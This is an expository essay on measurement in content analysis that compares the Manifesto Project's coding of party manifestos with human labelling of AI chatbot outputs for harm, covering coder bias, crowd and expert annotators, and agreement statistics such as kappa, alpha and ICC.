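Manifesto coders normally know which party's text they are reading, and they may have firm expectations about that party. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2018), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer gave ten coders 200 manifesto statements about immigration with randomly assigned party labels. Although the labels carried no information about the statements, they shifted the coding towards what coders would expect from the party named.

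The project's real data shows signs of the same habit. *Using Language Models to evaluate annotation bias in the Manifesto Project Corpus*, a University of Gothenburg thesis, compares how coders treated similar sentences from different parties. Coders disproportionately often put green parties' sentences about agriculture under Environmental Protection and their passages on sustainability under Anti-Growth Economy. The first of these choices seems to conflict with the 2002 rule that everything devoted to farming belongs under Agriculture.

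These habits do not affect rile, but a study of how much parties care about the environment would partly measure what coders already believed about green parties. The thesis is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned these parties at random. Green parties may also write about farming in ways that the thesis's language models did not detect.

Hiding a manifesto's party from coders can also hide context they need. The project hires country experts so that they can read each manifesto in light of the politics of its time and place. A promise to keep taxes at their present level, for example, means little to a coder who does not know that level. Coders also have to decide which foreign countries have a special relationship with the country whose manifesto they are coding. A useful compromise is to give coders the country and year but remove the party's name, though a well-informed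 coder will often guess it.

The equivalent for AI outputs is to hide which model wrote the text and keep the user's request visible. A coder who thinks of one company as careful may forgive an ambiguous answer from its model but condemn the same answer from a rival's model. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers, hides the models' names until after the vote. Testers should also remove sentences in which a model names itself, and mix the outputs so that coders do not see many answers from one model in a row. Some models also have a recognisable style, which is harder to remove without changing what is being studied.

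The manifesto evidence makes a similar bias likely for AI outputs, but it does not show how large that bias would be. A tester can measure it by repeating the experiment with chatbot answers and randomly assigned model names. If coders mark 12% of the answers harmful under one name and 8% under another, the name alone accounts for a difference of four percentage points. If coders could see the names in an earlier comparison, a difference of that size would then be poor evidence that the models themselves differ.

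### Experts or crowds

Another way to reduce the influence of one coder's expectations is to use many coders. For *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2016), Benoit and four colleagues asked online workers to judge sentences from British manifestos, with several workers reading each sentence, and combined the answers into party positions. These correlated at above 0.9 with positions from experts who had read the same texts. The method succeeded partly because the workers had a shorter list of categories to learn. Instead of choosing among 56, they decided whether a sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, and then how far to the left or right it was.

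Extra judgements don't always help, because a majority vote strengthens whatever reading most coders share, including a mistaken one. On the German tweets, a typical crowdworker matched the researchers on the writer's position 74% of the time. If five such workers made their mistakes independently, at least three would match the researchers on about 89% of tweets. For tone, one worker matched only 22% of the time, and the figure for five would fall to about 7%. Real gains would be smaller than this calculation suggests, because coders tend to make mistakes on the same difficult tweets.

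Crowd coders are cheap. Niemann-Lenz and colleagues paid each worker €4.50 for an estimated 20 minutes of work. In six hours they collected 4,500 readings, each of a single tweet, for €675, or 15 cents per reading.

A crowd should be good at labeling AI outputs when an attentive reader can assign the label from the text alone, such as whether a chatbot refused a request, changed the subject, insulted somebody or gave out a telephone number. A crowd is also a sensible choice when the label depends on how ordinary readers respond, such as whether they find an answer confusing.

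Crowds are a poor choice when the answer depends on knowledge that most of their members lack. Fifteen people with no medical training cannot establish a safe dose by voting, and they will probably share the same misconceptions. Judging whether instructions for making a weapon would work, or whether code contains a hidden weakness, also requires experts. Experts still need a written rule, because two chemists may agree that a procedure works but disagree about whether the policy allows a chatbot to describe it.

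### Finding the rule each coder applies

Some coders apply a rule that nobody intended, even after careful training. Asking them for their reasons is expensive, and people often explain their decisions inaccurately. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) infer the rule from the labels instead.

One method for comparing coders begins with a list of concepts that might matter, such as a user asking for advice or a model changing the subject. Software marks which concepts appear in each text. For each coder, a program then searches for a short set of rules that reproduces the coder's labels. One rule might mark a conversation as unsafe if it contains a false claim and the model also changes the subject. A conversation that matches no rule counts as safe. Comparing two coders' rules shows which combinations of concepts only one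 of them treats as unsafe.

To check the method, the researchers instructed a language model to label texts as two invented coders, Alice and Bob. Alice treated weapons as safe and Bob treated drugs as safe. The inferred rules recovered this difference. The texts came from a safety dataset that puts drugs and weapons in one category, and merging categories in this way can hide disagreement. If a batch contained 50 harmful answers about drugs and 50 about weapons, Alice and Bob would both report 50 harmful answers even though they disagreed on every one.

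The researchers then used the DICES dataset, in which 123 people rated the same 350 conversations between users and a chatbot. They compared each person's inferred rules with rules inferred from safety experts' labels. Some people had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. This was a mistake because the task was to judge only the reply. A developer could prevent it by asking separate questions about the user's message and the reply.

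Other differences came from gaps in the policy. Some raters considered it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject when it should have refused or corrected the user, and others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues accept that the policy did not clearly settle either case. A better remedy than more practice with the experts' answers is to decide whether changing the subject is an adequate response and add the decision to the policy, much as a manifesto coder records a new ruling in the protocol. More practice would teach these raters to conform without filling the gap in the policy.

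The inferred rules are approximations. The paper's headline accuracy is above 80%, but on the drugs and weapons texts the rules reproduced between 71% and 91% of the labels, depending on the coder. For one language-model coder, the rules identified only 47% of the answers it had marked unsafe. The method also cannot find a rule about a concept missing from its list, and it can show what two coders disagree about but not why. A developer should therefore read the conversations that a suspicious rule picks out before rewriting the policy, and then have coders label similar ones under the new wording. Oesterling and colleagues leave that last step to future work.

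## Measuring agreement between coders

Coders who have learned the same rule still disagree about some texts. To measure how much they disagree, a researcher has to choose whose labels to compare and which statistic to use. The Manifesto Project's choices hid much of the disagreement among its coders, and political scientists have argued ever since about how much harm that did.

### Whose labels to compare

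The simplest test is to give one coder the same texts twice, which content analysts call a test of stability. If somebody labels 200 chatbot answers in March and again in May, and 16 labels change, 8% of the labels were unstable. The test cannot detect consistent errors, because a coder who mistakes sarcasm for hostility will probably do so both times. The coder may also remember some of the earlier labels, which makes the coding look more stable than it is.

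In a test of reproducibility, two or more people label the same texts separately. The test picks up both each coder's inconsistencies and the differences between coders. Such tests assume that data are reliable if the coders agree on the categories, as Artstein and Poesio describe in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey of agreement measures for computational linguists. That assumption makes sense only if the coders work independently. If they discuss the texts first, they may agree only because one coder persuaded the others.

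The third design measures accuracy by comparing a coder's labels with reference labels. Benoit ranks it the strongest of the three because it also detects mistakes that all the coders share. But it detects them only where the reference labels are right.

A tester can run all three tests on one batch of answers. Two coders might label the same 200 answers, 50 of which have reference labels from a panel of experts, and each coder might relabel 30 of the 200 a few weeks later.

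### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of units that two coders label the same way. Its weakness is that coders who guess will also agree some of the time. Benoit's slides use an example from Krippendorff in which two coders each label ten articles yes or no.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 1 | 1 |
| Coder A: no | 3 | 5 |

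They agree on six articles, or 60%. Cohen's kappa compares that with the agreement to expect from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Coder A chose yes for 20% of the articles and coder B for 40%. If they had assigned labels at random at these rates, both would have chosen yes 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4) and no 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6), so the expected agreement is 56%. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / 0.44, or 0.09.

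Krippendorff's alpha has the same form here as in his test for unit boundaries, one minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement. For labels, the expected disagreement is calculated by pooling both coders' labels, which here gives six yes and 14 no. Two labels drawn at random from these 20 differ with probability 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. The coders differed on 0.4 of the articles, so alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or 0.095, which means their 60% agreement was hardly better than chance.

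Ten articles are far too few for a real test. If coder B had answered no instead of yes on one of the disputed articles, alpha would have risen to 0.24.

Kappa and alpha usually give similar values, and the choice between them is mostly practical. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders, and a version by Joseph Fleiss handles more. Alpha works with any number of coders, even if some skipped some units. It can also take the order of a scale into account, so when coders rate harm from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 4 and 5 can count as smaller than one between 1 and 5.

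### Rare categories

Most of the 56 manifesto categories are rare, and so are most of the properties people worry about in AI outputs. This makes raw agreement misleading. For example, two coders might each catch 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones, making their mistakes independently. The table compares their results on two samples.

| | Half the answers are deceptive | 2% of the answers are deceptive |
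|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 86% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.23 |

The coders are equally skilled in both columns, but in a sample of 1,000 answers with 20 deceptive ones, each coder correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 49. Most flags are therefore mistakes, and the two coders usually make them on different answers. Raw agreement is high only because both coders leave most honest answers unflagged. A coder who marked every answer honest without reading it would match the truth 98% of the time, but kappa would be zero.

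Some researchers consider this a defect of kappa, since the coefficient falls although the coders are no worse. The objection is fair when kappa is used to grade the coders, but the low figure is still informative about the labels, because a flag in the second sample is weak evidence of deception. Since kappa depends on how common deception is in the sample, a tester should not measure agreement on a sample with many deceptive answers and then report that figure beside a rate from ordinary answers.

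An overall coefficient can also hide a category that coders use very inconsistently. The usual remedy is to calculate kappa for each category separately, grouping all the others together. Benoit (2009), in *Issues and Challenges in Estimating Political Preferences from Text*, named Political Authority, which counts towards the right in rile, as one of many manifesto categories known to be especially prone to error.

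### Why 0.8 is not a certificate

Researchers use different thresholds for acceptable agreement. Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Tarouco, Madeira and Vieira (2022), who recoded six Brazilian manifestos in *Manifestos and ideology*, cited a more lenient scale that rates values from 0.61 to 0.80 as good. One of their kappas was 0.66, which is good on that scale but just below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier, in *Manuelle Inhaltsanalysen für das maschinelle Lernen*, found benchmarks in use from 0.60 to 0.90.

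No threshold could suit every use of the labels, because agreement on individual units differs from agreement on totals. For example, two pairs of coders have each labelled 1,000 chatbot answers as harmful or harmless.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful according to both coders | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful according to the first coder only | 0 | 50 |
| Harmful according to the second coder only | 30 | 50 |
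| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Harmful share reported by each coder | 10% and 13% | 10% and 10% |

Pair 1 passes the 0.8 test and pair 2 fails it badly. Yet if pair 1's first coder labelled the old version of a model and the second labelled the new one, the new version could look 30% more harmful even if both versions were equally harmful. Pair 2's coders would report the same rate of harmful answers for both versions. But pair 2's labels are much worse for training a safety classifier, because its coders agree on only a third of the answers that either of them flagged.

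Oschatz and colleagues simulated coding errors to study how reliable training data must be for machine learning. They recommend an alpha of 0.8 and found that systematic errors do more damage than random ones. Meeting that threshold doesn't rule out systematic errors, because coders who all make the same error still agree with each other.

### The project's own figure

The manifesto dataset's coder reliability figure is a correlation between category percentages, so it resembles the bottom row of the last table more than the kappas. A practice text might have 50 units, with ten on law and order, ten on welfare and 30 on the environment. A coder who swapped the law-and-order and welfare labels would get 40% of the units wrong and still have a perfect correlation.

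The coder's rile score would also be right, but the errors matter because the next text will have different proportions. In a manifesto of 100 units, with 30 on law and order, ten on welfare and the rest neutral, the same coder would turn a score of 20 into −20. No real coder would make errors this extreme, but a milder confusion between two categories can also cancel out on a balanced practice text and then distort the score of a party that talks mostly about crime.

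### The recoding experiment

Mikhaylov and colleagues compared codings of individual units instead of using this correlation. In an online test, they asked coders trained by the Manifesto Project and experienced in its coding to assign categories to two extracts, already divided into units, from the project's handbook. One extract came from the British Liberal/SDP Alliance's 1983 manifesto and the other from the New Zealand National Party's 1972 manifesto. The analysis included results from 17 coders for the British text and 12 for the New Zealand text.

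Mikhaylov and colleagues compared the coders with each other to measure the reliability of the coders and of each category, and with the handbook's official answers to measure the coders' accuracy. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" in both the dataset and the coding process, and that the project should greatly simplify its categories.

In some ways the test was likely to overstate the coders' reliability. The researchers discarded the worst set of results, and some coders may have seen the texts and their official answers during training. But the test could also understate reliability, because the coders were volunteers, who may take less care over an online test than over paid work. Two extracts in English are also a small sample of the project's collection. The experiment is good evidence that trained coders often disagree about these categories,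 but weaker evidence of the exact error rate in other texts, such as a Finnish manifesto.

Besides agreement, the researchers estimated a misclassification matrix, which gives the probability that a unit in each official category receives each possible label. To build the row for a category such as Law and Order, a researcher counts the labels that test coders gave to the units officially in that category. If 60% of the labels were Law and Order, 15% Welfare State Expansion and 25% other labels, those percentages form the row. The matrix shows whether the errors favour one side, which a user can't tell from a kappa of 0.5. Under certain assumptions, it can also be used to correct published totals.

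### Why random errors pull scores towards zero

A simplified matrix with invented numbers can illustrate the effect on rile. It has three groups instead of 56 categories, and its errors have no political slant.

| Official group | Coded as right | Coded as left | Coded as neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Left | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 80% |

A manifesto with 40 right-wing units, 15 left-wing units and 45 others has a rile of 25. A coder with these error rates will on average find 34 right-wing units (28 from the right, 1.5 from the left and 4.5 from the others) and 19 left-wing ones, for a score of 15. The coder misclassifies more right-wing units than left-wing ones because the manifesto contains more of them. Under this matrix every score shrinks to 60% of its true value, so a party at −25 would move to −15, and the distance between the two parties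 would fall from 50 points to 30.

Slanted errors shift scores in one direction. If coders read 20% of the neutral units as left-wing instead of 10%, with everything else the same, the score falls further, from 15 to 10.5. A centrist party would move to the left of zero, whereas random errors would keep it at zero.

Real test results look like a mixture of the two. In a chart from Benoit's slides, the median coder's rile score was 5.96 on a test whose official score was 25.2. Random errors alone would produce such a drop only if the coders had assigned about three-quarters of their labels at random. More likely, many of them shared readings that differed from the official ones. If so, the official coder may have been the one with unusual habits, and the test cannot show who was right.

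The gap is also large compared with the margins of error that users had before. The resampling method that Benoit and colleagues proposed in 2009 gives the British Conservatives' 1997 score of 25.7 a 95% interval of 20.7 to 31.4. The median coder in the test was 19 points from the official score, far more than the width of that interval. The texts are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that coding was a bigger source of uncertainty than the source researchers had been simulating.

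Random errors bias AI results in a different direction, because testers usually report the share of outputs with a rare property instead of a balance between two sides. If 3% of answers are deceptive and coders mislabel 5% of all answers at random, testers will report that about 8% are deceptive. Honest answers are so common that false alarms outnumber missed deceptions.

### The case for the scores

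In *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, McDonald and Budge defend the manifesto estimates as robust and valid across a wide range of research. Budge helped found manifesto research. They accept that every estimate contains some error, but argue that existing assessments of the random error were badly wrong, with one strongly overstating the data's reliability and another understating it. They offer their own reliability estimates for the data as a whole and for each country's party system, and a standard error for every score.

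Their method extends classical test theory, which psychologists developed for judging exams. The theory treats each observed score as a true score plus a random error and defines reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Under this definition, scores can be highly reliable even when coders' agreement on individual units is low. Suppose two coders with the error rates in the invented matrix label a manifesto of 1,000 units, and their errors are independent. They would agree on whether a unit is right, left or neither only 59% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.35. But their individual errors would mostly cancel out over 1,000 units, so their rile scores would typically differ by less than three points. Someone comparing parties has good reason to care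 more about the difference in scores than about the kappa.

Both coders' scores would be near 15, though, when the true score is 25. Defenders of the coding can reply to this too. If coding errors shrink every party's score by the same proportion, the order of the parties doesn't change, and neither do the scores' correlations with other variables. Most research on parties depends on order and correlation, so its results could still hold even with a good deal of shrinkage.

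That answer fails if some manifestos have worse coders than others. A party that stays at −20 will seem to move four points to the right if one coder shrinks its score by a tenth and the next shrinks it by three-tenths. It also fails when coders share a slant, or when one coder codes all of a country's manifestos with the same habits. Classical test theory assumes that errors are random and unrelated to each other, but a coder's habits produce errors that are systematic and related.

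Reliability in this sense also depends on which parties a researcher compares. If coding errors have a standard deviation of five points and the parties' true positions have a standard deviation of 20, reliability is 400 / 425, or 0.94. If the true positions have a standard deviation of only five, the same errors reduce reliability to 0.5. This is a good reason to estimate reliability separately for each party system, as McDonald and Budge do. A single figure for the whole dataset would overstate the reliability of any study of two parties near the centre.

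The two sides largely agree that coders mislabel units, but they disagree about how much of the error survives in the final scores and whether it is random. *Data quality in content analysis*, an article from the project itself, argues that tools for testing quality must suit the texts and the concepts, and that the project's purpose is to measure parties' preferences. From that point of view, agreement on single sentences matters as a means to measuring those preferences.

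The strongest evidence against relying on the final scores comes from reanalysis that allows for the errors. Mikhaylov's doctoral thesis, *Measurement issues in the comparative manifesto project data set* (2009), re-examined the link between parties' positions and government spending. He found that problems of scaling and uncertainty could explain most of the positive results reported in earlier studies. The thesis concerns one field of research, though one in which the data had seemed to work, and part of the problem was the formula for the scores rather than the coding.

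### Checks from Denmark and Brazil

Hansen (2008), who was outside this dispute, found in *Back to the archives?* that the project had treated nearly a third of the content of Danish manifestos, on average, as uncodable. Uncodable units stay in the denominator of rile, so a manifesto with a third of its text uncoded cannot score outside −67 to 67, however extreme the party.

The Brazilian study is more informative because it has two complete codings of the same documents. Tarouco and colleagues coded six programmes of the Workers' Party and the Brazilian Social Democracy Party, from the 2006, 2010 and 2014 elections, before the project published its own coding. The three coders followed the project's instructions and labelled the units independently. The kappas for the three pairs of coders were 0.88, 0.68 and 0.66.

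Tarouco and colleagues could not calculate kappa between their team and the project's coders, because the two groups had divided the texts differently. Instead they compared the share of each document that each group assigned to each category. One of their measures is the proportion of the two distributions that overlaps, calculated as one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The overlap was 0.45 to 0.64 for categories and 0.84 to 0.92 for the seven broad domains.

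The category figures overstate agreement because opposite errors cancel in an overlap of shares, as they do in the project's correlation. If the teams had labelled identical units, their percent agreement could not have exceeded the overlap, so on the worst document they would have disagreed about more than half the units. Another index, based on squared differences, gave 0.83 to 0.89 for the same comparisons, but squaring makes small differences almost vanish, and with this many categories most differences are small.

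Both codings put all six documents to the left of zero, and they agreed on the direction of three of the four changes between elections. The exception was the Workers' Party from 2006 to 2010, which moved right in the project's coding and left in the Brazilian team's. A historian using the project's coding would conclude that the party softened its programme in office. Much of the difference came from Labour Groups, a left-wing category that the project's coders used far more often. Both sets of scores lay roughly between −5 and −20, and a few points of error matter most when parties are this close together.

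The recoders had not taken the project's training, so defenders of the project can fairly say that its own coders would have agreed better with each other. In the same study, the project's scores across Latin America correlated at 0.80 with a survey of legislators and at 0.77 with a classification based on the views of country specialists. But they correlated at only 0.35 and 0.27 with scores from two other groups of researchers who had applied the project's method to some of the same parties, in samples of 19 and 11. The project's trained coders seem to have produced sensible positions, while outsiders with the same instructions could not reproduce them. This fits the suspicion that coders learn part of the rule from the training rather than the handbook.

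### What to report

Political scientists often leave out the information readers need to judge human-coded data. Of 150 articles in leading American political science journals from 2010 to 2024 that used human coders to produce original data, 30% gave no measure of reliability, 37% did not adequately describe the coders, and 41% did not explain the procedure well enough for anyone to repeat it. Only 29% met all three standards. In communication research, by contrast, almost every article reports reliability.

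*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that the coders who supplied the training comparisons agreed with each other about 73% of the time. With two answers to choose from and no ties, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so kappa would be roughly 0.45. A single agreement rate is better than none, but it doesn't show whether the coders disagreed mainly about pairs of equally good answers, which does little harm, or about pairs in which one answer was dangerous.

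The most useful thing to publish is therefore the full table of labels, showing how many units received each combination of labels from the coders. Readers can use it to calculate percent agreement, kappa and alpha, and to see whether one coder flags more than another. For AI outputs, the tester should publish a separate table for each model, because a pooled figure would hide whether coders agree more on one model's outputs than on another's.

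The table should contain the coders' labels from before they discussed their disagreements, because agreement after discussion is close to 100% by design. It should also cover the same mix of outputs as the published result, and come with a description of who the coders were, what training they had and how many units they both labelled.

Testers should also state how many times they ran the test. A team that retrains and retests its coders until kappa reaches 0.8 will sometimes pass by luck, so it should publish the kappa from a fresh sample coded after training has ended.

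Easy categories can inflate the result even without repeated tests. If the coders in pair 2 above also received 500 blank responses and labelled them all "no answer", their kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.87, although they would still disagree about the same 100 answers. A tester should leave the blanks out of the calculation and report their number separately.

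## Labelling harm and telling error from differing standards

Published figures for how well people agree about harm in AI outputs range from worse than chance to fairly good. Some of the variation comes from the coders, but much of it comes from what researchers asked them and which outputs they judged. A low figure is hard to act on because careless coders, an unclear rule and a real dispute about what counts as harm can all produce it.

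### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate what chatbots write to people with mental health problems. The researchers wrote prompts about risks such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and collected 90 responses each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist independently rated all 360 responses without knowing which model had written them.

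They scored eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The factors were severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps and "boundaries", which covered how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI and advised professional help.

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It has the same form as reliability in classical test theory, but splits the error into two parts:

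ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The variance between raters is high if some score more generously than others. The remaining variance includes both slips and disagreements about particular responses. The psychiatrists' ICCs ran from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three sets of ratings would raise reliability to 0.223 for boundaries and 0.556 for active listening.

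Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than would be expected by chance. A steady gap between raters can make alpha negative even if they don't rank the responses in opposite orders. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, they would disagree every time, while two ratings drawn at random from the pool would differ only half the time, so alpha would be about −1. The real ratings had a similar pattern. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Rater A used only 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 responses that A scored 4, C scored 163 as 2.

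In interviews afterwards, C said they gave a high mark only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three clinical approaches. A put avoiding direct harm first, B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know. The researchers doubt that more training would help, because agreement would require at least one rater to abandon a defensible clinical view.

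The scoring guide probably caused some of the disagreement. A score of 4 on boundaries requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A score of 2 is for a response with no disclaimer that oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. If the researchers had asked separately whether each response reminded users that it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional care, A and C might have agreed on both answers. They would still have disagreed about whether users need the reminder, but the labels would have recorded what each response contained.

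On both harm scales a 5 means no harm, and C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 were the highest of the three psychiatrists, so C apparently saw the least harm. Jafari and colleagues read the scores the other way round and describe C as seeing the most. If C also read the scales backwards while rating, part of the measured disagreement comes from that error. If not, C was the strictest of the three on boundaries but the most lenient on harm, and the account of C's approach needs revising.

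Raters disagreed especially widely on the most dangerous subjects. Their ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.598 points on responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 on ADHD. The average was slightly higher, 0.602, for responses about hallucinations. Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm.

The study shows that experienced psychiatrists with a shared scoring guide can disagree this much, but three raters, all trained in the United States, cannot represent the profession. Because there was only one psychiatrist for each approach, the study cannot separate the effect of the approach from that person's habits. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with their own earlier ratings.

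### Why other studies find more agreement

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better figure. The researchers built a test set for safety classifiers in 13 language settings, using rules from 17 regulatory documents. Five language models labelled every item, and the researchers kept only items on which at least four agreed. They then showed each item in a sample to ten people, along with the relevant rule, and asked whether the item broke it. Individual answers matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time. Agreement was 88.1% for simple requests but only 72.6% for AI responses, which the researchers had designed to sit near the edge of a rule.

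These percentages measure how often people agree with labels from models, not with each other. If each person matches the label on 72.6% of responses, two people might agree with each other on only about 60% (53% where both match the label and 7% where both depart from it). Guessing would produce about 50%. The figures would probably have been lower if the researchers had kept the items on which the models disagreed.

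In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) describe AIMS, a dataset of user prompts rather than AI outputs. They chose hard cases, which a group of classifiers had given a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. (An appendix instead describes them as prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong.) Six students labelled the prompts, and kappa was 0.55 on the 225 that more than one student labelled. If half the prompts were harmful, that kappa would mean 77.5% agreement, which is much closer to 81.6% than 0.55 looks. The team dropped 11% of the annotations, mostly because students had flagged the prompts for removal, so the dataset lost some of its hardest cases.

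The choice of items also helps to explain the psychiatrists' low ICCs. All four models wrote mostly decent answers, and the psychiatrists' average scores ran from 3.6 to 4.2. Suppose the variance between responses is 0.1, the variance between raters 0.2 and the remaining variance 0.7. The ICC is then 0.1. Adding enough terrible responses to raise the variance between responses to 0.9 would raise the ICC to 0.5, although the raters would be no better. Manifesto scores are likewise less reliable for a group of similar parties than for a varied one. For yes-or-no labels, kappa similarly falls when harm is rare.

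The question raters are asked matters at least as much. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied almost the same subject as Jafari and colleagues, using six clinicians as raters, and obtained an alpha of 0.77. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who might be suicidal. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it gave a crisis line. The most serious failing on the form determined the rating. The researchers also checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians feedback.

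*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) used five codes and found a similar pattern within one study, with higher agreement when coders could point to the words that settled the question. Agreement was 0.82 on whether a response gave a specific resource, such as a hotline number, and 0.64 on whether it directly recognised the risk.

A detailed form achieves this partly by settling disputes in advance. Under the clinicians' form, failing to ask about suicidal thoughts counted as dangerous, so the clinicians only had to notice whether the chatbot asked. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and psychiatrists elsewhere might reject its standard. Even with the form, the clinicians were unanimous on only 75% of ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common conflict was between "Best Practice"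 and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale.

Easy items also raise agreement. For *IndicSafe* (2026), Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 AI outputs in 12 South Asian languages, and they report agreement of 0.67 between annotators. A quarter of the prompts were harmless by design, and one of the four labels was "refusal", which is usually easy to recognise.

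### Who disagrees

Most safety datasets have only three to five raters for each conversation, too few to compare groups. DICES, the dataset in which Oesterling and colleagues looked for each coder's rules, has 123 per conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) recruited these raters in the United States from several age groups and racial or ethnic groups. The conversations came from people who had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe.

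Agreement among raters was low, with an alpha of 0.24 (*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, 2025), probably in part because the question was broad. *SimBench* (2025) gives the wording for a larger companion set, in which raters had to consider harmful content, bias and misinformation together and decide whether the last reply was unsafe "for any reason". The people who checked BabelSafe, by contrast, had a single written rule.

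Some of the disagreement is between groups of raters. Oesterling and colleagues compared majority labels from different groups in DICES. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by ice, and the chatbot answered warmly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a reply about tea for a cough, but less educated raters accepted it. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education caused the differences.

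Yet the 2025 study that reported the alpha found that demographic details were poor predictors of individual ratings in DICES. They predicted ratings better in two other datasets, one on toxic comments, where age mattered most, and one on politeness, where race mattered most. Groups can differ on particular conversations even when a person's age does little to predict how that person will label the next one. A developer with a demographically balanced panel may therefore still miss some of the main standards people apply. The three psychiatrists had similar qualifications, and their most important difference emerged only when somebody asked them about it.

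When people disagree about a label, usually at least some of them are sure of their answers. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) examined a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. They could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of their answers. Much of the variation came from people giving clear answers that differed.

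### Slips, ambiguity and different standards

Oesterling and colleagues divide disagreement into failures to carry out the task, ambiguity in the policy and differences in values. Suppose a chatbot tells a 15-year-old how to fast for three days, and a coder marks the answer harmless. The coder may have missed the user's age, which is a failure to carry out the task. The policy may forbid "dangerous dieting advice" without defining it, which is ambiguity. Or the coder may know the age and the policy but believe that accurate advice is safer than a refusal, because the teenager will otherwise turn to a worse source, which is a difference in values. The dataset records the same label in all three cases.

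Ambiguity can also lie in the text, as when a chatbot's reply might be sarcastic or sincere. Ambiguity and differing standards can be hard to separate. Somebody has to decide whether three days of fasting is dangerous, and that decision may reveal a dispute about values that the vague wording had hidden.

One way to estimate the share of slips is to let people reconsider their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items in the same sentence task, explained their labels and later judged whether the explanations were valid. Alpha was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after the researchers dropped labels that the annotators who gave them no longer accepted, and to 0.69 after they also applied the annotators' judgements of each other's labels. The first rise is a reasonable estimate of the effect of slips. The second is harder to interpret, because dropping labels that other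 people reject removes those based on unpopular standards as well as mistakes.

The pattern of confusions can also help tell error from differing standards. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels on political text in Setswana, a southern African language. Throughout the project, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair, which the researchers attributed to indirect criticism in Setswana politics. But kappa also fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over the project, and annotators confused every pair of labels more often in the later batches. Such a general decline points to careless work rather than ambiguous language.

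### Finding the source of a disagreement

Suppose two coders have labelled 400 chatbot responses as harmful or harmless and disagree about 80 of them, or 20%. The developer can first test stability by having each coder relabel 100 of the responses a month later without seeing the earlier labels. If both coders shared a standard and made random slips at the same rate, they would disagree with each other about as often as they disagreed with themselves. If each coder changes 8% of the labels, slips account for roughly 8 of the 20 percentage points, and the other 12 need a different explanation.

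People are inconsistent enough to make this comparison worthwhile. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators rated the same pictures again after five months. Their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.788, while ratings from different people correlated at 0.673. Comparing people only with each other would have overstated their differences of opinion, because some of the disagreement came from each person's own inconsistency.

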